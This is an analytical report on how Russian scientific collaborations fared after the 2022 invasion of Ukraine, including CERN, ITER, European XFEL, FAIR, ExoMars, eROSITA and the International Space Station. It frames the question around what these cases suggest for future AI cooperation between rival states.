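# Which scientific collaborations with Russia survived the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and what they suggest for AI cooperation

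## Scientific ties with Russia before 2022 and what counts as survival

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian institutes were partners in many of the world's largest research projects. They helped run detectors at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. They held about a quarter of the shares in an X-ray laser in Hamburg and built parts for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Russian crews lived alongside American ones on the International Space Station.

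A month after the invasion, *Russia-West scientific collaboration a casualty of Ukraine war* (Collen, 2022) listed the European Space Agency, CERN and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) among the institutions that had cut ties with Russia. This was premature for CERN, which had suspended Russia's observer status but kept its cooperation agreement with Russia until November 2024. Cooperation with Russia on ITER and the International Space Station continued without a break.

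People who plan technical cooperation on AI between rival states study this episode because the invasion affected many differently designed agreements at once, so their outcomes can be compared. An AI agreement between, say, the United States and China would face the same risk of a political rupture, meaning a sudden break between governments that puts existing cooperation in doubt.

### How Russia took part in international science

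The firmest tie was membership of an organisation founded by treaty. Russia is a founding member of ITER. It also signed the conventions behind two large facilities in Germany, the European XFEL (an X-ray laser in Hamburg) and FAIR (an accelerator centre in Darmstadt). Both are limited companies, and each country holds its shares through a national body. The Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre in Moscow, holds Russia's shares in the European XFEL. According to FAIR's page on Russia, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom holds the country's shares in FAIR.

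These stakes were large. According to Cramer's *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities*, €250 million of Russian money filled a gap left when Spain, Italy and others pulled back from their commitments during the 2008 financial crisis. Russia also promised FAIR €178 million, or 17.3 per cent of its construction costs. Cramer attributes the spending to a policy of opening up Russian science, building strength in nanotechnology and making the economy less dependent on oil and gas, but also sees it as a projection of power. Russia later took a smaller share, 6 per cent, in the ESRF, a synchrotron X-ray source in Grenoble.

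Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, so it could attend some council meetings but not vote. It also had a cooperation agreement with an end date. Even so, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutions worked at CERN, making up some 7 per cent of the workforce on its main collider and the experiments there, according to Physics Today's *In Ukraine, science will need rebuilding postwar* (2022). Several hundred of them came from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, an intergovernmental laboratory that Russia mostly funds and that has a separate agreement with CERN.

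Intergovernmental forums connected officials and experts who did not share a research facility. Russia was one of eight states on the Arctic Council, which had more than 120 approved projects when the war began, and it set fish quotas for the Barents Sea with Norway through a joint commission. It had also belonged since 2013 to the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's ruling body suspended Russia from the agency with effect from 11 May 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*.

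Institutes also worked together through ordinary grants and contracts. The German Research Foundation, Germany's largest research funder, had put about €110 million into more than 300 German–Russian projects over the three years before the war. MIT had helped found Skoltech, a technical university outside Moscow, about a decade before the war. These ties had no treaty behind them, and a funder or university could end one with a letter.

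### How a war reaches a laboratory

War can stop joint research through political decisions, sanctions or practical problems such as a missing visa. All three arose within weeks of the 2022 invasion, often affecting the same project.

A political decision is a choice to stop cooperating when no law requires it. Governments, funders and laboratory councils all make such choices. German institutions acted fastest. On 25 February, the day after the invasion, Germany's Alliance of Science Organisations recommended a freeze on academic cooperation with Russian state institutions, and DESY, the accelerator centre in Hamburg, suspended its own. DESY's head, Helmut Dosch, told Physics Today that the centre had never before frozen scientific cooperation for political reasons. The German Research Foundation followed on 2 March, freezing funding, joint events and any exchange of data, samples or equipment.

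The European Commission stopped preparing four grants involving five Russian organisations under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and withheld payments to Russian entities under existing contracts. It also put every running project with a Russian participant under review, according to EU Reporter's *Commission suspends co-operation with Russia on research and innovation* (2022). A council can even make such a decision without the member concerned and still keep it as a member, as the ESRF's did with Russia, which retained its 6 per cent share. Russia declined to attend an extraordinary meeting in March 2022, and the remaining members suspended new collaborations with Russian institutes and invitations to Russian organisations to sit on advisory bodies (ESRF, 2022).

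Sanctions bind a laboratory regardless of what its governing council wants. The EU's main instrument is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), which dates from Russia's first attack on Ukraine and which the EU has extended many times since. Several of its provisions affect research.

Export control is the oldest of them. The regulation restricts dual-use goods and technology, which have both civil and military uses and include some lasers, sensors and electronics that laboratories need. Its definition of technical assistance includes help with repair, development, manufacture, assembly or testing, so an engineer who helps a Russian colleague repair a restricted detector may break the rules without shipping anything. Where the regulation allows exceptions, the exporter has to apply to a national authority for a licence. In the version in force in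 2019, for example, authorities could approve certain exports under contracts that predated August 2014.

Article 2a of that version, drafted by the Council of the European Union, adds a second barrier by prohibiting the sale or transfer of dual-use items to any Russian body listed in an annex. It might therefore be legal to supply a scientific instrument to one Russian institute but not to another.

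An amendment of April 2022 prohibited support from EU, Euratom or national programmes to Russian bodies under public ownership or control, according to Sanctio's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*, a summary of the regulation's changes. Most Russian research institutes belong to the state, so the ban covered them. The Commission had decided to stop paying them about five weeks earlier, and the amendment barred it from resuming.

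Payments in the other direction can fail even when they are legal. The Kurchatov Institute used to send its annual contribution to the European XFEL through Gazprombank, which came under American sanctions in late 2024. European XFEL's management report for that year, *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*, says that the Russian money was ready and that a legal opinion confirmed European law allowed the transfer, since the EU had listed neither the institute nor the bank. Yet in February 2025 the company and its own bank were still looking for a safe way to receive it. The report attributes the difficulty to both the American sanctions and the internal compliance rules of European banks.

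Some projects have a sanctions exemption, a clause or licence that permits dealings that sanctions would otherwise forbid. The EU wrote one for ITER years before the invasion, according to Science|Business' *CERN to cut ties with Russia as other research infrastructures mull links* (2022).

Practical obstacles also hindered collaboration, without any decision about science. The EU closed its airspace to Russian aircraft within days of the invasion, which ended direct flights. Freight slowed or stopped. A Russian physicist whose residence permit depended on a post at a foreign laboratory lost the permit along with the post. In late 2024, Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* concluded that collaborations had withered because it was hard to move money, goods and people, apart from any formal restrictions.

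It is often hard to tell which of these causes disrupted a collaboration. TAIGA, a cosmic-ray observatory near Lake Baikal, had about 90 scientists, most at Russian institutes and a handful in Germany and Italy. A camera, mirrors and other parts for its third telescope were due from Germany in late February or early March 2022. Razmik Mirzoyan, a TAIGA leader at the Max Planck Institute for Physics in Munich, assumed that sanctions had stalled the shipment but never found out, because on 9 March Mirzoyan called a video meeting and put the whole collaboration on hold. Mirzoyan told Physics Today that carrying on as if nothing had happened "seemed unnatural".

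### Formal and working survival

A membership can stay intact while the work under it stops, because an organisation's rules on votes and expulsion govern what its members may decide, not whether a bank transfer goes through or a visiting scientist is admitted. This report therefore distinguishes two kinds of survival. Formal survival means that the agreement or membership stays legally in force, whether or not joint work continues. Working survival means that people, data, money or equipment still move between the sides.

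The European XFEL has much of the first and little of the second. In June 2026, European XFEL (2026) still listed Russia among the 12 countries that had signed its convention. The Kurchatov Institute holds 26 per cent of the company, second only to Germany's 57 per cent. As of early 2025, shareholder meetings continued without restriction, and management put important decisions to a vote of all 13 shareholders, including the Russian one.

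Scientists at Russian institutes, however, cannot use the laser, because the company reads EU sanctions as barring anyone with a Russian affiliation from its experiments. Russians who work at institutions elsewhere may still take part. T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons* describes one team that lost its chance to use the laser. Egor Pritotsky and colleagues from three Russian institutes wanted to study materials that switch state under laser pulses, as a step towards optical processors. They discussed the plan online with European XFEL staff on 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion. On 22 March the facility announced that it would accept no new applications from Russian organisations, and the team later broke up.

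Since 2024 the facility has set each country's operating contribution partly by how much its scientists use the machine, and with no Russian users Russia's share fell to about 17 per cent, a spokesman told T-invariant. Russia seems not to have paid even that on time. European XFEL received 82 per cent of the contributions due for 2024 and wrote down its claims against one unnamed shareholder, which added €25.9 million to its expenses. That is roughly 17 per cent of its annual budget of about €155 million, so the shareholder was very probably Russia. The company had enough cash in reserve to cover such a gap through 2026.

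Some collaboration also continued on a small scale without a formal agreement that could be suspended. In 2022 a physicist in Vancouver was still meeting half a dozen theorists in the United States, Europe and Russia on Zoom to discuss quantum gravity, though they assumed that the Russian security service was listening. Their work did not require shipping equipment.

### Five outcomes

Taken together with the date of any break, the two measures sort the cases into five outcomes.

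A collaboration counts as continued if its agreement stayed in force and substantial joint work went on without a general halt, even under new limits. ITER meets this definition. The Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026), reported on 2 December that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management. CERN's agreement with JINR also meets it, though less clearly. CERN permits no new joint projects under the agreement, but its council kept it in 2024 for five more years, and 321 JINR scientists are still associated with CERN, according to Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research deeply embedded in Russia's military efforts*.

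Other ties remained legally in force but involved little work, as at the European XFEL and FAIR. Some were paused and then partly resumed, as when the Arctic Council halted all its work in March 2022 and a few months later restarted only the projects that didn't involve Russia. CERN's agreement with Russia itself expired after CERN declined to renew it.

The remaining group ended at once, meaning that one side stopped the work within weeks and it never restarted. The clearest example is MIT's partnership with Skoltech, which MIT ended on 25 February 2022. The joint Mars rover of the European Space Agency and Russia fits less neatly. In March 2022 the agency had only suspended the collaboration, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian scientists* still treated a lasting break as a possibility, but the joint mission never resumed.

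Suspensions generally blur this boundary. A suspension is a reversible halt that leaves the agreement in force, but DESY's *Measures in response to Russian invasion of Ukraine*, which applies "until further notice", was still on the centre's website in May 2026. Where the halted work is based on a treaty or a shareholding, as at FAIR, a suspension differs from an end because Russia keeps rights that it can use later. For a grant programme or an agreement between two institutes, a halt of more than four years is hard to tell from an end.

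| Case | Form of tie | Outcome as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Intergovernmental agreement | Continued |
| ITER | Treaty membership | Continued |
| CERN and JINR | Laboratory agreement | Continued |
| Norwegian–Russian fisheries commission | Intergovernmental forum | Continued |
| European XFEL | Treaty and shareholding | Kept in law, little work |
| FAIR | Treaty and shareholding | Kept in law, little work |
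| Arctic Council | Intergovernmental forum | Paused and partly resumed |
| CERN and Russia | Laboratory agreement | Ended at expiry |
| European–Russian Mars rover | Agreement between space agencies | Ended at once |
| Horizon Europe funding for Russian state institutes | Grants | Ended at once |
| MIT and Skoltech | Contract between universities | Ended at once |

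## Programmes that one side could stop alone

Most of the ties that ended immediately were based on a grant, a contract or a partnership between two institutions. These are quick to set up because no parliament has to ratify them, but either party can stop doing its part without the other's consent.

### From a recommendation to a ban

Germany's Foreign Office responded on the day of the invasion by recommending a freeze on academic relations with Russia, and the German Rectors' Conference, which represents universities, cancelled a meeting with Russian institutions about joint master's degrees, according to Science|Business' *German universities told to freeze ties with Russia in retaliation for invasion* (2022).

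The next day, the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany (2022), whose ten members include the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation, issued a statement that covered Russian businesses as well as state institutions. It recommended that German research money no longer benefit Russia, and that members hold no joint events and start no new projects. The Alliance left the decisions to each organisation, but the main ones followed its advice within days.

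Much of the halted work had years left to run. The German Research Foundation froze funding for its joint programme with the Russian Science Foundation, which it had renewed for three years in 2021. Some university leaders objected. Kurt Deketelaere, secretary general of the League of European Research Universities, told Science|Business that there was no reason to "punish innocent universities and academics" for what their government had done.

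The freeze lasted. Germany's research ministry (BMBF) reported in *Russian Federation and Belarus* that joint projects had either ended or gone on without their Russian and Belarusian partners. It called a resumption "inconceivable" while the war continued.

MIT left Skoltech just as quickly. In 2019 it had approved a five-year extension of the partnership despite outside concerns about national security, according to Times Higher Education's *MIT ends Skoltech partnership over Ukraine war*. But the contract allowed MIT to terminate, and it did so on 25 February 2022, after its president, L. Rafael Reif, consulted senior colleagues and decided that the relationship had to end.

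Nine joint three-year projects had been running since mid-2020. Skoltech said that each institute would decide whether to keep supporting them after seeing the interim reports due that week, according to Interfax's *MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation* (2022). Skoltech expressed regret on 28 February, but it couldn't hold MIT to the remaining years.

The European Commission took longer, because stopping payments did not remove Russian institutes from its projects. When it suspended payments in early March, 78 Russian organisations were taking part in 86 active projects under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that preceded Horizon Europe. Only 29 of them had been awarded EU money, €12.6 million in all, according to the Commission's *Commission suspends cooperation with Russia on research and innovation* (2022), so the other 49 had no EU payments to suspend.

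On 8 April the Commission moved from suspension to termination. The research commissioner, Mariya Gabriel, announced that the Commission would end its grant agreements with Russian public bodies (Science|Business, *EU commissioner announces new research sanctions for Russia*, 2022). New EU sanctions adopted the same day provided the legal basis. The Commission used them to terminate 117 Russian participations in Horizon 2020 projects, according to *Informal COMPET Prague Lunch Debate*, a discussion paper for a meeting of EU ministers later that year.

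The rule for new funding was broader. The Commission would not sign Horizon Europe contracts with any organisation established in Russia, public or private, except case by case for purposes such as humanitarian aid. Individual Russians could still apply for some fellowships and European Research Council grants, subject to a check against the sanctions list.

All this had little effect on the EU's programme, since Russian participants had received only about €14 million of Horizon 2020's budget of nearly €80 billion. It mattered more to CREMLINplus, a €25 million project with ten Russian members, than to most projects. CREMLINplus existed to connect Russian research facilities with European ones, and it had little left to do without the Russians.

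### The American policy of 11 June 2022

The United States imposed economic sanctions and export controls at once but said nothing about scientific cooperation for more than three months, as Mitch Ambrose of the American Institute of Physics noted. The White House then set out its policy in the roughly one-page *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* (2022).

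It committed the federal government to "wind down" its research ties with research institutions in Russia affiliated with the Russian government, and with individuals there who still worked for those institutions or under their direction. These ties included funding, staff and administrative links as well as joint research. Federal agencies were also to limit their contact with the leaders of such institutions and with anyone who had publicly supported the invasion.

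Research centres that the government funds but does not run, and similar bodies that worked with Russia under federal grants or contracts, had to ask their supporting agency what to do. Non-government institutions could decide for themselves, so a private university could keep a Russian partner, at least where no federal money paid for the work.

Projects begun or funded before the invasion could run to completion, but agencies would start no new ones in the affected fields. Cooperation that international law required could also continue, so the policy did not take the United States out of ITER.

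In the last fiscal year before the pandemic, 220 scientists from Russian institutions used the Department of Energy's X-ray sources and other shared facilities. When Ambrose wrote, the department had not said whether they could return.

American agencies could stop a grant midway, as German ones could, but the White House chose to let running projects finish. A programme that one side can stop alone can end suddenly, but how suddenly depends on what the more determined side wants.

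### ExoMars: a finished spacecraft with no way to Mars

The European Space Agency (ESA) and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, agreed in 2013 to explore Mars together, after the United States pulled out of the project in 2011. Their first mission put the Trace Gas Orbiter around Mars in 2016. The second was to deliver a European rover, Rosalind Franklin, which can drill two metres down to look for traces of past life. Its launch was set for September 2022.

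Russia contributed nearly everything needed to get the ExoMars rover from the factory to the surface of Mars. ESA's *FAQ* (2023) and RussianSpaceWeb's *ESA, NASA revive ExoMars project* describe the parts and their replacements, which are listed below.

| Russian contribution | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Proton rocket, launched from Baikonur in Kazakhstan | American Falcon Heavy, launched from Florida |
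| Descent module and landing platform | New European lander, with a platform by Airbus |
| Engines for the final braking | Supplied by NASA |
| Radioisotope heaters to keep the rover warm | Supplied by the US Department of Energy |
| Infrared spectrometer on the rover | Enfys, developed at Aberystwyth University in Wales |
| Neutron spectrometer on the rover | None |

The Russian descent module contained a European computer, radar and parachute system, and the European rover carried two Russian instruments. Neither side could fly the mission without the other, so either could stop it.

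Four days after the invasion, ESA (2022) called an ExoMars launch that year "very unlikely". *ExoMars suspended* (2022) reports that ESA's council, on which Russia has no seat, voted unanimously on 17 March to suspend cooperation with Russia on the mission. It also confirms that work on the International Space Station would continue. By 13 April every element of the Mars mission had passed its flight readiness review (ESA, 2022), and the launch campaign at Baikonur was originally due to begin that month.

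On 12 July, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, announced that its council had decided to end the partnership for good. He explained that the war and the sanctions that had led to the suspension were continuing. Russia responded by threatening to stop using a European robotic arm on the space station, according to SpaceNews.

It is unclear how far sanctions forced ESA's decision. DW's *ESA won't go to Mars this year* (2022) quotes Aschbacher as having called the September launch "practically impossible but also politically impossible". A launch would have meant sending a finished European spacecraft to a Russian-run site during the war, and it is hard to imagine ESA's member states agreeing to that even without a legal obstacle.

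In November 2022 those states agreed to pay for a new mission. SpaceNews reported that a group led by Thales Alenia Space won the main €522 million contract (about $567 million at the time) in April 2024. A £150 million British Airbus contract for the landing platform seems to be part of that sum, since the 2024 contract had already assigned Airbus the same systems.

The American rocket adds $175.7 million, according to Payload's *SpaceX Won A Mars Mission That Might Get Cancelled*. Together the main contract and the rocket come to roughly $740 million. This is only a rough measure of what it cost to replace Russia, because the main contract also pays for maintaining and upgrading European hardware, and the total leaves out the American engines and heaters and the Welsh spectrometer.

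The launch has slipped six years, from September 2022 to late 2028 at the earliest. Building and qualifying a new lander takes at least three or four years, and good opportunities to fly to Mars come only about every two years. ESA has also chosen a slow, two-year route so that the rover lands in 2030, well clear of the global dust storm season.

NASA, the new partner, can also leave. The White House proposed ending NASA's part in the mission in its 2025 budget request and did so again in 2026, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA’s Mars Rover to Launch Aboard SpaceX Falcon Heavy in 2028* (2026). NASA has continued anyway, and in April 2026 it chose the rocket and approved the start of work on its contribution, according to its *Rosalind Franklin Support and Augmentation (ROSA) Project*. ESA's director of science, Carole Mundell, has said that Europe could build the missing elements itself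 if it had to.

Testing continued through 2026. In May, ESA showed film of a full-scale model of the lander being dropped onto a platform tilted at 20 degrees. By October, a full-size model of the rover had completed two months of drive-off tests onto simulated Martian ground, according to *Rosalind Franklin Rover Stand-In Tackles A Tilted Descent* (Cowing, 2026).

Russia has no comparable recovery under way. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Lev Zeleny, director of the Space Research Institute in Moscow, said the cancellation had effectively ended Russia's Mars programme for the foreseeable future. Russia got its lander hardware back, but could not use it for a mission without the European components.

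ESA replaced some smaller collaborations much faster. In April 2022 it also withdrew from three Russian Moon missions, Luna-25, Luna-26 and Luna-27. By then it had secured another flight for its lunar drill on a NASA-led mission and was buying one for a navigation camera from a commercial provider. Finding another flight for an instrument is far easier than replacing a rover's lander.

### eROSITA: a telescope that one side switched off

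eROSITA is a German X-ray telescope on a Russian spacecraft, Spektr-RG, which also carries a Russian telescope. It launched from Baikonur in July 2019 and was meant to survey the whole sky eight times. The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics, near Munich, leads the German side.

On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, the German team used a scheduled contact with the spacecraft to put the telescope into safe mode, in which it collects no data. The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics' *Statement on the status of the eROSITA instrument aboard Spektr-RG (SRG)* (2022) attributed this to a recommendation to freeze cooperation with Russia. The telescope had completed four of its eight surveys.

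The institute hoped to resume as soon as circumstances allowed. Kruesi reported in Science News that mission leaders described safe mode as "standard, reversible".

In June 2022 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Rogozin, said in a television interview that Russian specialists had orders to start work on restarting the German telescope, with or without Germany's agreement. Rashid Sunyaev, the Russian astrophysicist who was the mission's scientific director, objected, warning that the telescope might break down if anyone restarted it without Germany's consent, according to DW's *Russia plans to restart German telescope unilaterally* (2022). He added that acting alone would only deepen mistrust.

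Russia does not appear to have carried out the threat. *Future eROSITA data releases*, a page the German consortium eROSITA-DE updated after July 2026, still lists the telescope as in safe mode since 26 February 2022. Germany could stop the observations alone, but restarting them safely required both countries.

The German consortium could still analyse and publish its share of the data already collected without asking Moscow, because the partners had agreed in advance who owned what. They divided the sky into two halves along a line through the centre of the Milky Way and its poles. Data from the western half belong to the German consortium and data from the eastern half to the Russian one.

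Their first release, in January 2024, contained about 900,000 X-ray sources, the largest such catalogue published until then, according to HEASARC, NASA's archive for high-energy astronomy. The second followed on 31 July 2026. It lists close to two million sources from the first three surveys, according to the Max Planck Society's *Most comprehensive census of the high-energy universe to date* (2026). This release contains only catalogues, without the underlying measurements that came with the first. The project's final report, *eROSITA (extended roentgen survey with an imaging telescope array)*, mentions a further release planned for 2028.

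These catalogues cover only half the sky, and nobody can recover the observations that the telescope would have made since February 2022.

### Russia's withdrawal from French Guiana

Russia also suspended a joint programme, the Soyuz launches from Europe's spaceport at Kourou in French Guiana. The launches took place under a 2005 agreement with ESA and needed Russian specialists on site to prepare the rockets. Aviation Week's *Roscosmos Suspends Soyuz Launches From French Guiana* reports that the EU imposed sanctions on the rockets' manufacturer on 25 February 2022, cutting it off from Western goods, technology and money.

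Rogozin announced the response on social media the next day. SpaceNews reported that Roscosmos suspended the launches and recalled all 87 Russians at the site, who worked for several companies. The next launch had been due on 6 April, according to the Malay Mail (2022).

ESA could only "take note" of the decision. The withdrawal left five publicly funded missions without a rocket, including the Euclid space telescope, the EarthCARE Earth-observation satellite and two launches for Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. ESA had to start looking for other rockets.

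Rogozin blamed the sanctions, and they might well have ended the launches anyway once Europe needed to pay for another rocket. But Russia withdrew before ESA's member states met on 28 February to discuss their joint programmes.

### Links that lasted

Such programmes can survive a rupture. The clearest example is the Trace Gas Orbiter, the other half of ExoMars. When ESA ended its work with Roscosmos on the rover, it did not include the orbiter in that decision.

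Two of the orbiter's four instruments are Russian-led. One measures the atmosphere, and the other detects neutrons from the surface, which helps locate water. In early 2024, two years into the war, ESA was still using Russian ground stations to receive the orbiter's scientific data under an agreement with Russia's space agency, according to ESA's FAQ.

ESA has not explained the exception in detail, but several features of the orbiter probably helped. It had been at Mars since 2016, so nobody had to ship hardware or build anything new. The Russian instruments contain French and Bulgarian parts and serve international science teams, so switching them off would have hurt European researchers too. ESA also publishes the data for anyone to use, which makes it harder to argue that the cooperation gives Russia a private benefit.

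A German institute switched off eROSITA even though it too was already in space, needed no new exports and produced data that both sides wanted. The institute did so because the German science organisations had recommended a general freeze, with no exception for experiments already under way. ESA's member states instead reviewed their Russian projects one at a time and could keep those that still made sense.

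The American policy preserved some links for a similar reason. It separated existing projects from new ones and let private institutions decide for themselves. Most of these links were temporary, because existing grants could run to their end but had no successors. The orbiter has no such end date soon. Wilson (2026) reported in *Europe's Mars orbiters* in September 2026 that the spacecraft was healthy and could probably operate well into the 2030s, but did not mention whether the Russian instruments were still switched on.

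## A shared system neither side can run alone: the International Space Station

ESA suspended the Mars rover mission in March 2022 but kept working on the International Space Station. Both projects needed Russia, but the rover was still on the ground and could go into storage, while the station was in orbit with people living on it.

### Dependence and benefit

Two partners benefit mutually if each gains something from working together. They are mutually dependent, a stronger condition, if neither can run the shared system safely without the other. A partner that leaves a project that is only mutually beneficial gives up the gains. Germany, for example, lost years of observations when it switched off eROSITA, but the spacecraft flew on and the Russian telescope on board kept working. Leaving a mutually dependent project also endangers the departing partner's own equipment and the people it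 has sent.

The space station weighs about 420 tonnes and orbits about 400 kilometres up, where traces of atmosphere slow it down. Unless engines push it back up from time to time, it will eventually fall to Earth, and large pieces will reach the ground. It also has to keep the right orientation, or its solar panels and antennas will point the wrong way.

Russia provides most of the propulsion for both tasks. *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, states that the station relies on Russian capabilities for propulsion. The engines are on Zvezda, a Russian module launched in 2000, and on the Progress cargo ships that dock with it. Zvezda also provides living space, flight control and power distribution, according to Aviation Week's *Space Ops*.

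The US segment, which includes the European, Japanese and Canadian parts, has the large solar arrays and supplies power to the Russian segment. American gyroscopes hold the station steady most of the time without burning fuel, and Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit or the station has to make a larger turn.

| Function | Russian segment | US segment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the orbit | Engines on Zvezda and docked Progress ships | Occasional boosts by visiting cargo ships |
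| Holding orientation | Thrusters for large manoeuvres | Gyroscopes for routine control |
| Electricity | Smaller solar arrays of its own | Main solar arrays, which also supply the Russian side |
| Carrying crew | Soyuz | Crew Dragon, built by SpaceX |

Cosmonauts train mainly on the station's Russian systems and astronauts mainly on the American ones, so at least one person from each country has to be aboard at all times to operate the two segments, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). If every American left, the solar arrays would still produce electricity, but nobody aboard would be fully prepared to repair them.

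### The 1998 agreement

The United States, Europe, Japan and Canada agreed in 1988 to build a space station without the Soviet Union. They invited Russia to join in December 1993, and Russia accepted within two weeks. All the partners signed a new intergovernmental agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, published the English text in *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). The agreement has been in force between Russia and the United States since 27 March 2001, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

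Under the agreement, each partner owns the modules it supplies, must keep them working, and has legal control over them and over its own citizens aboard. The United States leads on overall planning, integration and safety requirements, but each partner writes and applies the detailed safety rules for its own modules. The joint management bodies aim for consensus, and separate memoranda between NASA and the other agencies set out what happens when they can't reach it.

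Any state can withdraw by giving at least one year's written notice, after which the partners must try to agree on terms that let the programme continue. Because Canada's robotic arm is "an essential part" of the station, Canada would also have to make sure that the United States could keep using it, by handing over spare parts, software and drawings. The United States would pay compensation for any elements it took over. Russia accepted no duty like Canada's, although the station needs Russian engines at least as much as it needs the arm. If Russia gave notice, the other partners would have a year to negotiate for the use of Zvezda, with no guarantee of success.

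The agreement has no clause for expelling a partner. Even if it did, the other partners would gain little by expelling Russia in a crisis, because Russia would still own and control the modules that keep the station in orbit.

The agreement also has no end date. The years mentioned in news about the station, such as 2024, 2028 and 2030, are how long each partner has promised to keep operating it. The agreement would stay in force even if those promises expired. It can therefore easily survive formally, but that doesn't guarantee much, because each partner's financial obligations depend on its government providing the money. A government could run down its part of the station without withdrawing from the agreement.

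Two less conspicuous provisions of the agreement mattered after 2022. Under one, partners are to minimize payments to each other, including by bartering. Under the other, they should normally exchange the technical data needed for safety and for connecting the modules without the restrictions that apply to other data. But the agreement does not override national law, so a government can still block a transfer through its export controls.

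### Threats and routine work in 2022

On the day of the invasion, President Biden said new American sanctions would degrade Russia's space programme. Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, responded on Twitter by asking who would save the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. In early March he shared a Russian state news agency's video in which cosmonauts appeared to leave the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei behind in orbit. In April he said normal relations on the station would be possible only once the sanctions were lifted.

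But Kathy Lueders, who ran NASA's human spaceflight operations, told reporters on 28 February that the agency had seen no sign at the working level that the Russians were less committed. She also said it would be very difficult to run the station without them. Flight controllers in Houston and Moscow kept working together, and on 30 March Vande Hei landed in Kazakhstan in a Soyuz with two cosmonauts, as planned.

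Rogozin's threat drew attention because Russian engines kept the station in orbit. But Russia could not have carried it out without endangering its own cosmonauts and losing its only outpost in space. Because the two sides depended on each other, each could threaten the other but had a strong reason not to follow through.

Sharing the station did not make Russia more careful in general. In November 2021, three months before the invasion, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, creating at least 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The station's crew included Russians, and NASA OIG notes that the crew had to take shelter in their spacecraft.

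Public and working relations differed most sharply in July 2022. Early that month, Roscosmos published photographs of three cosmonauts on the station holding the flags of Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked Russia for using the station to support the war. Later that month, in the same week that ESA ended the rover partnership, NASA and Roscosmos still announced an agreement to fly each other's crews.

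### How the seat swap works

Under that agreement, an American flies on a Soyuz and a Russian flies on a Crew Dragon, and neither agency pays the other. The 1998 agreement encourages this kind of barter. NASA previously paid Russia to carry its astronauts because it had no crew spacecraft of its own between the last space shuttle flight in 2011 and the first Crew Dragon missions in 2020.

The purpose is to keep both nationalities aboard if one type of spacecraft stops flying. In June 2026, for example, three of the crew had arrived on a Soyuz and four on a Dragon. The Soyuz had carried two Russians and the American Chris Williams. The Dragon had carried two Americans, a French ESA astronaut and the Russian Andrey Fedyaev. If either spacecraft had needed to leave early, at least one American and one Russian would have remained.

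This already happened in January 2026, when NASA brought a Dragon crew home early because a crew member had a medical problem. Until the next Dragon arrived in February, Williams was the only American aboard, and he was there because of the swap.

Russia has also needed help. According to Zak's *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*, a service platform at the Baikonur launch pad collapsed in November 2025, causing delays throughout Russia's 2026 schedule. A Russian seat on each Dragon meant Russia could still get cosmonauts to the station if its own launches were delayed.

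An earlier accident left an American dependent on Russia for his return to Earth. Frank Rubio, the first American to fly under the swap, launched in September 2022 with two cosmonauts. In December their Soyuz lost its coolant while docked. NASA had no spare vehicle to send, so Roscosmos launched an empty Soyuz to bring all three home. Rubio spent 371 days in space instead of about six months, the longest single flight by an American.

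The agencies' accounts of the cause have not always matched, but the disagreement did not delay the rescue. Russia first blamed a tiny meteoroid. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, said in April 2023 that the two agencies had "pretty well ruled out" that explanation, but in 2024 NASA's inspector general described the cause as a probable strike by a meteoroid or debris.

Barter also avoids the payment trouble that Russia had with the European XFEL, where a lawful contribution got stuck between banks. But NASA still needs a waiver from an American sanctions law on weapons proliferation to spend money in Russia on the station. Congress first granted the waiver so that NASA could buy Soyuz seats. According to SpaceNews, the cooperation still required an extension of it in 2023, even though the agencies were by then swapping seats.

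### From "after 2024" to 2030

The White House announced in 2021 that the United States would operate the station until 2030. Europe and Japan agreed in 2022 and Canada in 2023, but Russia did not commit to that date.

Yuri Borisov replaced Rogozin in July 2022 and announced within days that Russia would leave the project "after 2024". He soon made clear that he had set no date, though many people had taken him to mean as soon as 2024 ended. He doubted that Russia would stay until 2030, because it had little research left to do there and some of its modules were in poor condition. Sergei Krikalev, who ran human spaceflight at Roscosmos, told a NASA briefing in August that the phrase "could mean 2025, 2028 or 2030" and that the decision would depend on the station's technical condition.

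In April 2023 Borisov wrote to the other agencies that the Russian government had agreed to continue until 2028. Two days after Roscosmos announced this, Nelson told Congress that joint operation "goes on today without a hitch". He was defending NASA's budget and had reason to sound confident, but crews and cargo kept arriving from both sides, which supports his basic point.

NASA then waited three years for Russia to commit to the period after 2028. Russia extends its commitment in four-year steps, so officials did not expect a decision until 2025 or 2026. It came in July 2026, when NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, went to Baikonur for a Soyuz launch. He was the first NASA chief to attend one there since 2018. Isaacman and Dmitry Bakanov, who now headed Roscosmos, agreed to operate the station and swap seats through 2030. NASA made no announcement of its own but confirmed Bakanov's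 account to SpacePolicyOnline.com, a news site on American space policy.

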